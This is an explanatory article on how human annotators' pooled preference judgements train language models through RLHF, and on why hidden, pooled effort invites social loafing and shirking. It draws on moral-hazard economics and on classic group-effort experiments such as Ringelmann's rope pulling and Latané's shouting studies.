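# Social loafing and hidden shirking in pooled human feedback for model training

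## How human judgements are pooled to train models

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. As a result, it reproduces whatever that writing contains, including harmful and biased passages, so developers then adjust it towards answers that people judge to be better. Some of those judgements come from annotators, people whom a developer or its contractor pays to judge or write model outputs for training. An annotator typically sees a prompt with two responses and records which is better. The developer pools these records, sometimes millions of them, from many annotators and trains the model on them.

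Judging well takes effort that the developer cannot see, and pooling combines each annotator's judgements with other people's. These conditions allow both social loafing and shirking. Social loafing means putting in less effort when one's work is combined with other people's than when it is kept separate. Shirking means putting in less effort than one is paid for because the payer cannot observe it, and it can happen even when a person works alone.

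### From a choice on a screen to a trained model

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. Annotators first rank model outputs. The developer then combines the rankings wherever several annotators judged the same output, trains a second model on the combined rankings to score outputs, and uses those scores to train the language model further.

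Suppose a prompt asks for a message to a landlord about a broken heater. Response A is three firm sentences with a deadline, and response B is four friendly paragraphs. The annotator reads both and clicks on B. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, and an early one at the AI company Anthropic offered eight levels and no tie option. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Anthropic and others still reduced such answers to a binary signal before training. The only record of the annotator's reading is then a preference label, which is one row of data containing the prompt, the two responses and a 1 or a 0.

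The model that scores outputs is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. To connect the numbers with the annotators' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability that a response is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose the firm message to the landlord, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 in that message's favour.

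In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO updates the language model directly, using the same labelled preference pairs that would otherwise train the reward model.

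The pools can be large. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model for image generators, trained on about five million pairs of votes. Visitors to Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare outputs, voted on images from more than 100 models over about fourteen months. Before training, the developers removed voters they considered careless. The final reward combined the human preference score with separate scores for following the prompt and for leaving out unwanted additions.

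### How far developers relied on human labels in 2026

Human preference is now one training signal among several. Where a task has a correct answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass a test, software can check the output, so annotators don't have to compare answers. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes preferences as the fallback for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. A language model can replace the annotator even for these comparisons. Coyne describes such AI feedback as much cheaper and easier to scale, and adds that in initial studies it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. Lambert says many teams new to the field leave out human data altogether.

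Leading developers still use human judgements. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes one such project, in which the data-labelling company Snorkel had freelancers with software engineering backgrounds compare code from two models and choose the version they preferred. The freelancers spent about an hour on each task and did not know which versions of the models they were judging. OpenAI is less specific. Its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions information that human trainers and researchers provide or generate, alongside a growing use of synthetic data.

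Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because developers mostly buy labels from vendors, whose default terms often forbid the buyer to publish them. Outsiders also normally never see the detailed instructions that buyer and vendor agree on for the annotators. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, the buyer pays about $500,000 for weekly batches of data over six weeks, and can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality.

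Disclosure rules have so far added little on this point. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data in a list of text types but does not state who supplied the preferences or how anyone checked them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* includes "human-generated text" in a similar list.

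*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found the same reticence when it scored 13 companies on twelve questions about how they acquire data. The average was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. These scores also cover web crawling and licensed data, so they are only a rough guide to openness about annotators. The questions on human-made data concern its sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections. None of the twelve questions covers how a company checks whether its annotators took care. Outsiders have to infer that from public datasets, experiments on other workers, or what annotators report.

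### Where effort drops out of sight

Suppose that 70 out of 100 careful readers would choose a firm message to a landlord (A) over a friendly one (B). Worker 118, who is in the minority, read both messages and chose B because a deadline seemed likely to sour relations with the landlord. Worker 204, near the end of a shift, chose B without reading either message. Their rows in the dataset are the same apart from the worker number. The developer can use that number to trace each choice to a person, but not to find out what the person did before clicking.

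In many other kinds of labelling, the developer could check the label against a known answer, such as whether a photograph contains a cat. Liu and colleagues point out that preference annotation typically has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately prefer different responses. Lambert notes that the winning response need only be better than the alternative on the screen, and in some pairs both responses are correct or both are wrong. An inspector therefore could not point to a rule that Worker 204's click breaks.

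A developer mixes each annotator's labels with everyone else's, and often with AI-generated data, then measures the finished model on dozens of scales. Liu and colleagues argue that the model's performance is therefore a delayed and noisy proxy for any one annotator's effort, and that judging a person by it is nearly impossible. Vendors do review work as it comes in. Freelancers who spoke to Business Insider described an approval layer at Snorkel that sent some submissions through several rounds. Reviewers can return work that departs from the guidelines, but they have little basis for doing so when an annotator only chooses between two acceptable messages.

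### Loafing, shirking and other causes of bad labels

An annotator can shirk whenever their effort is hidden, even when labelling an entire dataset alone for a flat fee. Social loafing happens only when an annotator's work is combined with other people's. The annotator may then make less effort because each label is only one vote in a majority or one row in five million, even if pay and checking are the same as for solitary work.

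An experiment could in principle distinguish loafing from shirking. A fall in effort is loafing if it results from combining the work while pay and checking stay the same, and shirking if it results from the payer seeing less of the work while the grouping stays the same. Commercial annotation seldom allows this comparison, because pooling work also tends to hide it from the payer. Liu and colleagues consider only hidden effort, which economists call moral hazard, in a model with one company and one annotator. They assume, without testing it, that "human nature" will lead unmonitored annotators to save effort by labelling at random.

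A label can also be poor when the annotator has made a full effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expertise, fatigue, instructions, culture and interface design among the influences on human judgements. An annotator who lacks the skill to spot a fluent wrong answer may study it for an hour and still prefer it. Using a more expert annotator would help, but paying the same one more would not. Fatigue is closer to shirking, since tired annotators also read less closely, but rest restores their care. An annotator who skims because nobody is checking needs a reason to read carefully.

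Unclear instructions can make annotators disagree even when they are all trying. OpenAI's 2022 instructions told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that an annotator could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view, and suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. All three can then answer carefully and consistently while judging different things.

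Honest disagreement is harder to classify, because whether worker 118's choice is a bad label depends on what the developer wants annotators for. A choice the developer would not have made is an error, however careful, if annotators are there to extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, but it is a legitimate vote if they are there to represent the public. Coyne finds both attitudes, and mixtures of them, in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off in selecting annotators. The same year, Anthropic's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them for agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. Under a cut-off like OpenAI's, the choices of workers 118 and 204 count equally against them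 whenever the researchers agree with the majority.

Last, an annotator may have no preference to report. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no view on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues look for non-attitudes in two preference datasets. They expect them mainly where the judgement is abstract or depends on values, and accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect stable preferences. An annotator with no view may have read every word, and asking for more effort would yield another arbitrary answer.

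### The coin-flip model of effort

To reason about care in numbers, Liu and colleagues use a deliberately simple model. On each item the annotator either judges with care or flips a coin. The probability of judging with care is the commitment rate, written η (the Greek letter eta), which runs from 0 for pure coin-flipping to 1 for full care. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator chooses response A. A careful judgement happens with probability η and picks A with probability p; a coin flip happens with probability 1 − η and picks A half the time. Adding the two routes gives the probability of seeing A in the data:

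P(A chosen) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Carelessness therefore pulls every choice rate towards one half. In the landlord example, p is 0.7. If annotators judge with care 60% of the time, A wins 62% of the labels instead of 70%, and the best-fitting gap in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.49. A would also win 62% if every annotator were careful but opinion were more divided, with p at 0.62. One round of choices on an item is not enough to distinguish low effort from a close call; that requires further information, such as a second answer from the same annotator.

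Discarding minority answers does not solve the problem. With η at 0.6, careless coin flips for B make up 20% of all labels and careful choices of B make up 18%. A developer who deleted every B would lose almost as many careful judgements as coin flips, and would keep the coin flips for A, which make up another 20% of all labels.

The model gives an annotator the same η on every item, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. People may well skimp most on long or tedious comparisons. The model also makes no allowance for partial care. A more damaging assumption is that careless labels are random. Someone in a hurry can choose by an easy cue, such as length or tidy formatting, or can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The careless choices then no longer split evenly, so the model doesn't hold. If the shortcut picks A with probability q, the observed rate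 becomes ηp + (1 − η)q.

Suppose that worker 204 and everyone else who skips the reading click on the longer message, which is B. Then q is zero, and A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Most labels now favour B, even though careful readers favour A, and collecting more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain. Under the coin-flip model, the response that careful readers favour keeps its majority as long as η is above zero, and more labels make that majority easier to detect.

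## What economic theory predicts when effort is hidden

The coin-flip model takes an annotator's commitment rate as given. Economists have long studied what makes people work hard or slack off when careful work takes effort that the payer cannot see. Some of this research covers teams whose members produce something together while an outsider sees only the total, and some covers a single worker whose results depend on both effort and luck. Paid annotation is closer to the single-worker problem, but pooling adds further difficulties.

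### Free riding in large groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if all of them are rational and would gain. Many social scientists had assumed that they would. The argument applies to collective goods, which the members of a group cannot keep each other from enjoying. Someone who contributes to such a good bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a fraction of the benefit, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows.

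Olson also asked whether anyone would notice a missing contribution. In a small group, a member who stops contributing visibly raises the burden on the rest. They may then stop too, and the fear of that can keep everyone contributing. The philosopher David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* recounts. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project fails without him, but a thousand neighbours cannot. In a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody reacts to it. Olson held that such a group normally gets none of the shared good unless someone compels the members to contribute or rewards each contributor separately, as a trade union does when it gives its members cheaper insurance.

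Annotators on the same project share an interest in good labels, because the buyer may cancel the contract if the labels are bad enough, and then everybody loses the work. By Olson's reasoning, this shared interest will not keep them careful, because one annotator among 500 who reads every response closely bears all the tedium of doing so and barely changes the chance that the contract survives.

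The reasoning assumes that people are narrowly self-interested, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other motives that matter. People want to think well of themselves and to be well thought of by others, which encourages them to do their part. They also dislike being the "sucker" who works while others slack off, which can make them hold back even when contributing would benefit them.

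### Teams that share what they produce

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz describe two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. No one can tell from the weight they load in a day how much each man lifted, so either can ease off and leave the other to bear part of the loss. Their solution is a monitor who watches the individual workers and can replace them. The monitor keeps whatever remains after paying everyone else, which gives him a reason to watch closely.

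A simple example shows how large the loss can be without a monitor. Suppose a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts, effort e costs the person who makes it e²/2, and n members share the output equally. An extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the team gains from more effort until the marginal cost, which is e, reaches 1. But each member receives only 1/n of that extra output, and so stops at e = 1/n. In a team of five, everyone chooses 0.2 instead of 1, and total output is 1 instead of 5. After subtracting the cost of effort, each member ends up with 0.18 instead of 0.5. No member gains by working harder alone, even though all five would be better off if they all worked harder.

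Unequal shares would not solve the problem. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that no rule for sharing out the whole output makes everyone work efficiently if pay can depend only on the total. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, gives a full proof and explains why a simpler argument is not enough. The simpler argument is that each member must receive the full value of any extra output in order to work efficiently, and five people cannot all receive the whole of the same unit. This rules out only schemes in which pay changes smoothly with output, so it does not cover a bonus for reaching a target, for example.

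The full proof also covers bonuses. Suppose all five team members are working at the efficient level of 1, and one cuts back to 0.9. That person's effort cost falls from 0.5 to 0.405, a saving of 0.095, while the team's output falls from 5 to 4.9. To deter the cut, the rule must reduce that person's pay by at least 0.095. Because nobody knows who cut back, it must reduce all five members' pay by at least that much, or 0.475 in total. But a team that always pays out everything it produces cannot impose this penalty, because its total pay falls only by the 0.1 drop in output.

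A team can deter shirking if it is allowed to withhold money from its members. An owner could pay each member 0.8 when output reaches 5 and nothing when it falls short. A member who shirked would then save at most 0.5 in effort and lose 0.8 in pay, and the owner would keep the remaining 1 when output reached 5. Holmström saw this as a reason for having an outside owner, whereas Alchian and Demsetz had emphasised the need for someone to watch the workers.

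The scheme is fragile, though, because a little bad luck would cost everyone their pay. Everyone doing nothing is also a stable outcome, since a member whose colleagues are idle would have to put in five people's effort to earn 0.8. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that paying out less than the whole output does not generally secure efficient effort when members are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Under some conditions, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low, can secure efficient effort from such a team while still paying out the whole output.

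### One worker and a noisy signal

An employer with a single worker knows who produced a poor result, but still cannot tell shirking from bad luck. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, illustrated this with a repairer who looks after a machine. How long the machine runs before it breaks is random, but more effort makes the average run longer. An employer who could see the effort would demand the right amount and pay a flat wage. One who sees only the running time has to pay more for longer runs. In the paper's numerical example, the best such contract gets half the effort the employer could have demanded with full information, and their combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

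The employer could get more effort by tying pay more tightly to running time, but the repairer would then lose more whenever the machine broke by chance. A risk-averse worker will not accept that gamble without higher average pay, so the employer has to weigh extra effort against the cost of the risk. Holmström's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), a Nobel lecture, gives a formula for the best compromise when pay is a fixed sum plus a share α of measured output:

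α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the worker's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. With the cost of e²/2 from the team example, c″ is 1 and the worker chooses an effort equal to the share α. A worker who doesn't mind risk gets the full share and works at level 1. If rσ² is 4, the best share is 0.2, and a person working alone puts in as little effort as a member of the five-person team.

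In theory, hidden effort causes no loss if the worker is risk-neutral. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain in that case. The employer can in effect rent out the job for a fixed fee and let the worker keep everything it produces, which gives the worker an incentive to make the efficient effort. This arrangement is of little use for annotation, because an annotator could hardly afford a fee that reflected the income from a language model.

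Suppose a developer compares five of an annotator's choices with an expert's and pays a bonus for at least four matches. A careful annotator who agrees with the expert on 80% of such items earns the bonus 74% of the time, while someone flipping a coin earns it 19% of the time. The bonus rewards care, but careful annotators still miss it in about one of every four audits. Rauh (2018) describes the same problem in production generally, where an employer who judges workers by their individual output will also punish people who had bad luck.

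Auditing more items makes the signal more accurate, but even a rough signal can be useful. Holmström proved that any signal is worth using if it adds information about effort and costs nothing to obtain. This holds even for casual supervision, and the employer can save money by checking at random. With an accurate check and a severe enough penalty, a tiny chance of inspection would be enough to deter shirking. Developers can seldom impose so severe a penalty, because an annotator doing casual work may have little to lose beyond a payment or a place on the project.

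Other people's results can also help separate effort from luck. If everyone who labelled a batch did badly, the batch was probably hard. Holmström explains that comparing workers can filter out such shared influences. He also warns in the lecture that comparisons may harm cooperation or lead to collusion among people who work together.

### Which problem fits annotation

Companies normally pay annotators by the hour or item. Annotators do not receive a share of the finished model's earnings, so Holmström's theorem about sharing a team's output does not apply to them directly. Liu and colleagues instead use the single-worker model, with the commitment rate η as the hidden effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) takes the same approach. In both cases, the company offers a contract, and the annotator then decides how carefully to work. Both combine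 payment with some check on the labels, because the company cannot reward care it has no way to observe.

If no one checks the work, a careful label and a coin flip earn the same, so the theory predicts that a purely self-interested annotator who finds careful reading tiresome will not do it. In practice people often do some work willingly, and Holmström allows for this by assuming that the first stretch of effort is no burden. The theory cannot determine how much work people will do willingly.

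Payment by the item also gives annotators a reason to hurry. If each comparison pays $1, an annotator who spends five minutes on each one earns $12 an hour, while one who skims each pair in a minute earns $60. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs like this, in which workers divide their time between a task that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. The employer can reward quality directly, even if the measure is poor, or can weaken the reward for quantity so that workers lose less pay by being careful. If there is no measure of quality and the two tasks compete fully for the same time, then in their model it is best to offer no incentive for either. This supports hourly wages, which at least do not penalise slow reading.

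Strong rewards for a countable result can also lead to manipulation. Holmström gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. An annotator on piece rates who copies a chatbot's verdict similarly produces work that the payer counts but does not want.

Pooling doesn't change an annotator's hourly or per-item pay, but it makes individual effort harder to see. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams allow more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer observes only their joint output. Their approach resembles a statistical test, in which the employer looks for signs of shirking amid chance variation. If each person's output varies independently with the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the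 total grows with the square root of the number of people. In a team of 100, a shortfall of one person's standard deviation is therefore only a tenth of the total's standard deviation. This is one reason a finished model provides so little evidence of any one annotator's effort.

Developers can see more than the total output, because each label can carry a worker number. *Joint Production in Teams* extends Holmström's 1982 problem to output with several dimensions, and finds that with enough dimensions, a rule can usually divide all the output among the team and still secure efficient effort. For five people who each choose a single level of effort, two dimensions are enough. But an extra measurement helps only if it changes with effort, and a label like worker 204's looks the same whether or not anyone read the messages.

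### When one vote decides

Pooling can also weaken an annotator's sense that careful work matters. Psychologists call a person's sense that nothing they do will change the group result "dispensability", and they have tested experimentally how it affects effort. Under majority vote, one can calculate how justified that sense is.

Suppose that three annotators judge the same item and that one response is right, in the sense that most careful readers would prefer it. Two of the annotators each choose it 70% of the time, independently of each other. The third annotator's vote decides the result only if those two disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. In a panel of five, the other four must split two against two, and the probability is 0.26. In a panel of nine it is 0.14. The answer also depends on how accurate the others are:

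| Number of voters | Others right 50% of the time | Others right 70% of the time | Others right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

An annotator's vote matters least when the other annotators are careful. In a panel of nine whose other members are right 90% of the time, one vote changes the result on about one item in 200. If the others become careless, each vote is more likely to change the result, so annotators who care about the result have more reason to make an effort. This may keep effort from collapsing altogether.

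Reading with care takes the same time whether or not anyone else judges the item, but it improves the result less in a group. Suppose an annotator who flips a coin is right half the time, and would be right 80% of the time by reading both responses. For an annotator working alone, reading raises the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points. In a panel whose other members are right 70% of the time, it raises that chance by about 13 points with three voters and 4 points with nine. When every part of the work is essential, however, others cannot make up for one person's poor work. In pin-making, an example Rauh uses, a pin without a sharp point is defective however well everyone else did their part.

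These probabilities affect effort only if the annotator cares about the result and at least suspects that other people are judging the same item. A flat wage gives the annotator no financial reason to care, because it is the same whatever the result. Paying annotators for agreeing with one another would give them a financial interest in the other votes, but it would also reward them for guessing what others will say. If a developer collects only one label per item, that label always decides its row of data, and it is dispensable only in the looser sense that the row is one of thousands or millions.

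Developers use redundant labelling, in which several annotators judge the same item, because it should reduce errors. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if each annotator relaxes because two others are judging the same item, and individual accuracy falls to 70%, the majority is right only 78.4% of the time. That is worse than one careful annotator, and the developer has paid for three labels instead of one. In the coin-flip model, this drop in accuracy means the commitment rate has fallen from 1 to about 0.67.

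A majority vote of three is no more accurate than a single careful annotator once individual accuracy drops to about 71%. With five voters at 70% individual accuracy, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and it does worse than the single careful annotator only when individual accuracy is below about 67%. Larger panels would still be a poor remedy if their size made people put in even less effort.

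The theory does not say how much people will slacken. The fall from 80% to 70% is an assumption for experiments to test.

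## Laboratory experiments on effort in groups

The voting calculations assumed that annotators relax when other people judge the same item, but economic theory could not give the size of the effect. Psychologists have measured this effect for more than a century, mostly in physical tasks such as pulling a rope or shouting, where instruments can record effort directly. They first had to separate reduced effort from poor coordination, because six people may pull with less than six times the force of one either because each tries less hard or because they pull at slightly different moments.

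### Ropes and blindfolds

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, ran the earliest of these experiments in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993). He measured how hard people pulled on a rope alone and in groups. One person averaged 63 kg, three people together 160 kg, and eight 248 kg. If each group member had pulled as hard as a person alone, three would have reached 189 kg and eight 504 kg. Pairs achieved 93% of their potential, groups of three 85%, and groups of eight only 49%.

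The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that poor coordination could account for all of the force lost in Ringelmann's groups. Three people form three pairs who have to pull in time with each other, and eight people form 28. Groups of three lost 29 kg of force and groups of eight lost 256 kg, which is between 9 and 10 kg per pair in both cases. Ringelmann's workers may therefore have tried just as hard in groups as alone.

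Later psychologists could not settle the matter from Ringelmann's own account, because most knew his work only from a brief German summary published in 1927. In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) pointed out that the summary gave no details of the procedure. Pullers may have slipped, pulled at different angles or wasted effort holding up the rope. The researchers therefore built a wooden frame with footrests and a taut rope at doorknob height, and tested 102 male students in groups of six. Pairs pulled at 91% of their potential and groups of three at 82%. The decline almost stopped after that, with groups of six pulling at 78%.

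To isolate effort, Ingham and colleagues then replaced the other pullers with actors. Each student wore a blindfold and took the front position on the rope, with up to five actors behind him posing as fellow students. On the trials that counted, the actors did not pull, but the nearest one made the rope sway an inch or two and some of them grunted. No student became suspicious. Because the student was always pulling alone, nobody else could spoil his timing, and any loss of force had to come from him.

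The 36 students in the analysis pulled at about 90% of their solo force when they believed one other person was pulling, and at about 85% when they believed two or more were. Force had fallen by 22 percentage points in real groups of six, compared with 14 in imaginary ones. Reduced effort would therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the loss in groups of six and nearly all of it in pairs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different students and slightly different equipment.

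The design also had a flaw, because students who were not pulling stood and watched. A student who believed he was pulling alone also believed he had an audience of five, while in a supposed group of six he had no audience except the experimenters. He might have pulled harder alone because he was being watched, rather than easing off in a group because he had help.

### Clapping and shouting

Bibb Latané and two colleagues at Ohio State University wanted a task that needed less equipment. In the first of two experiments in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979), eight groups of six male students sat in a semicircle in a soundproofed room and clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. They did this alone and in groups of two, four and six, while a meter four metres away recorded the sound. Sound pressure per person fell from 3.7 units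 alone to 2.6 in pairs, 1.8 in fours and about 1.5 in sixes, or 71%, 51% and 40% of what the same people produced alone.

The drop is much steeper than for rope pulling, partly because sound waves can cancel one another, voices point in different directions, and people are not at their loudest at the same instant. The second experiment separated these losses from reduced effort, and also kept the audience constant. Six new groups of six men wore blindfolds, and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they could not hear themselves or anyone else. Before each trial, a voice announced who was to shout. On some trials, one man heard through his headphones that one or all of the others would shout with him, while the others heard that he would shout alone.

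Men who believed that one other person was shouting with them produced 82% as much sound as they did alone, and those who believed that five others were shouting produced 74%. In the same experiment, men in real pairs produced 66% and men in real groups of six produced 36%. Reduced effort therefore accounted for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in real pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in real groups of six. Latané and colleagues summarised the loss as about half reduced effort, which they named "social loafing", and half poor coordination.

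| People in group | Ringelmann, rope, real groups | Ingham, rope, real groups | Ingham, rope, imaginary groups | Latané, shouting, real groups | Latané, shouting, imaginary groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 91% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 85% | 82% | 85% | – | – |
| 6 | – | 78% | 86% | 36% | 74% |
| 8 | 49% | – | – | – | – |

*Output per person as a share of solo output. The shouting figures come from the second experiment.*

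Latané and colleagues considered several explanations. People might have expected the others to slack and held back to keep things fair, or they might have aimed for a respectable amount of noise, which is easier to reach with help. The researchers thought the second explanation unlikely because, before the first trial, each group had to answer in chorus that it would shout as loudly as it could.

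The remaining explanation applies Olson's free-rider argument, treating the experimenter's approval as the shared reward. If nobody can tell who made which part of the noise, a member of a group of n who shouts a little louder gets only 1/n of the extra approval. The incentive to make an effort is therefore half as strong in a pair as it is alone, and a sixth as strong in a group of six.

Effort fell much less than that. The men who thought they were shouting with five others put in about three-quarters of the effort they put in alone. Either the experimenter's approval was a small part of their motivation, or most people will do what a polite stranger asks even when they could do less without being noticed.

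The experiments also differ on how effort changes as groups grow. Latané and colleagues fitted a curve in which individual effort declines with the 0.14th power of group size. Extended to a pool of 500 people, the curve would predict effort at 42% of the solo level. In Ingham's experiment, students' effort stopped falling once they believed they had two partners, which suggests about 85% of the solo level for a pool of any size. Neither experiment tested groups of more than six people, so neither supports a forecast for a pool of annotators.

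### Whether anyone can tell who did what

When the men in these experiments joined a group, two things changed at once. Other people were now contributing, which could produce loafing, and the experimenter could no longer tell how loud each man was, which could produce shirking. Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Latané separated these two changes in 1981.

Shepperd describes their first experiment, in which students in blindfolds and headphones again shouted either alone or while believing that one or five others had joined in. They were again quieter in the imaginary groups. The experimenters then gave each student a separate microphone and explained that they could now measure every person's shouting on every trial. After that, students shouted as loudly with others as alone. However, everyone received the microphones in the second half of the session, so practice or a wish to oblige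 the experimenters could have contributed to the change.

A second experiment varied whether students believed that the experimenters could measure their individual shouting. Some believed this was possible only when they shouted alone, as in the 1979 study, and they loafed in groups. Others believed it was always possible, and they kept up a high effort whatever the size of the group. The rest believed it was never possible, and they made little effort even when they shouted alone.

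The third condition is the most relevant to annotation because the students in it held back even when they shouted alone. Much of what psychologists call social loafing therefore seems to be shirking in the economist's sense, which groups happen to make easy. If so, a developer who gave each annotator a separate dataset, but still could not see how carefully anyone worked, would recover little of the lost effort.

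Latané and colleagues had already suggested that the men, who shouted both alone and in groups, may have saved their strength for the trials on which they could earn credit. Part of the measured difference would then reflect this shift of effort rather than a general reluctance to work in groups. Annotators who can tell which parts of their work a reviewer will check have the same reason to save their attention for those parts.

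### A name on the work is not enough

Knowing who did a piece of work does not by itself show whether they did it well. In a 1985 experiment that Shepperd reviews, Harkins and Jeffrey Jackson asked students to list as many uses as they could for a knife. Half expected the experimenters to count their ideas individually, and half expected their ideas to be pooled. The experimenters also told some students that everyone had the same object, so that their counts could be compared, and falsely told others that each person had a different one.

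Students whose ideas could be counted individually produced more than students whose ideas were pooled, but only when they thought that everyone had the same object. If the objects differed, a count of 15 might be excellent for one and poor for another, so nobody could judge effort from the count. Students in that position produced no more than anonymous students did. Psychologists use the term "evaluation potential" for the combination of a known author and a standard for comparison.

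Preference labels usually have a known author but no standard to judge them by. If Harkins and Jackson's result holds for annotation, recording worker IDs will do little on its own to make annotators read more closely. They would also have to believe that someone can use those IDs to judge their work.

People can work harder even when only they can judge their own work. Kate Szymanski and Harkins found in 1987 that students whose contributions were anonymous to the experimenters still worked harder when they expected to learn the previous term's average score, because they wanted to know how well they had done. Providing an average would be an easy remedy for tasks with a score, but an annotator choosing between two acceptable messages has no score to compare.

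Shepperd notes that people who expect to be evaluated may produce more ideas but less creative ones, particularly when the task demands originality. People who care about the experimenter's opinion will put effort into whatever the experimenter appears to be counting.

### When the group does not need the work

Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, found that people can loaf even when everyone can see their work, so hidden effort does not fully explain loafing. In three experiments, they varied how much a person's effort mattered to the group's result by changing how members' scores combined. Under one rule, the group received the score of its best member, which made weaker members dispensable. Under another, it received the score of its worst member, so stronger members could ease off because their extra effort could not raise the result.

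The first experiment put 189 students of high or low ability into groups of two, four or eight. Ability had opposite effects under the two rules, as predicted. Group size had no effect, which the researchers attributed to a fault in the procedure. After they corrected it in a second experiment with 73 students, effort under both rules fell as groups grew. Group members were identifiable at every size, so anonymity could not explain the drop. A third experiment, with 108 students, gave people feedback on performance, from which they could learn how dispensable they were, and broadly confirmed the pattern.

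Kerr and Bruun's experiments are the clearest evidence in the older literature for social loafing as distinct from shirking, because effort fell while each person's work stayed visible. A developer who made annotators' effort visible would therefore not necessarily get full effort. Under a majority vote, an annotator on a large panel of careful people is dispensable in much the same way, although Kerr and Bruun's rules made the result depend on the best or worst member rather than the majority. Unlike Kerr and Bruun's students, annotators often don't know the rule or the size of their group, and may assume that they alone are judging an item or that a dozen other people are judging it too.

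People's beliefs about their partners also affect how hard they work. Norbert Kerr showed this in another 1983 experiment, in which students pumped air to reach a set target. Shepperd reports that students with a capable and hard-working partner did less than students working alone, since the partner's effort could be enough for the pair. Students with a capable partner who slacked off also did less, which Kerr interpreted as a refusal to be the "sucker". Students who worked for themselves beside the same slacker kept up their effort, so the students in pairs were not simply copying a bad example.

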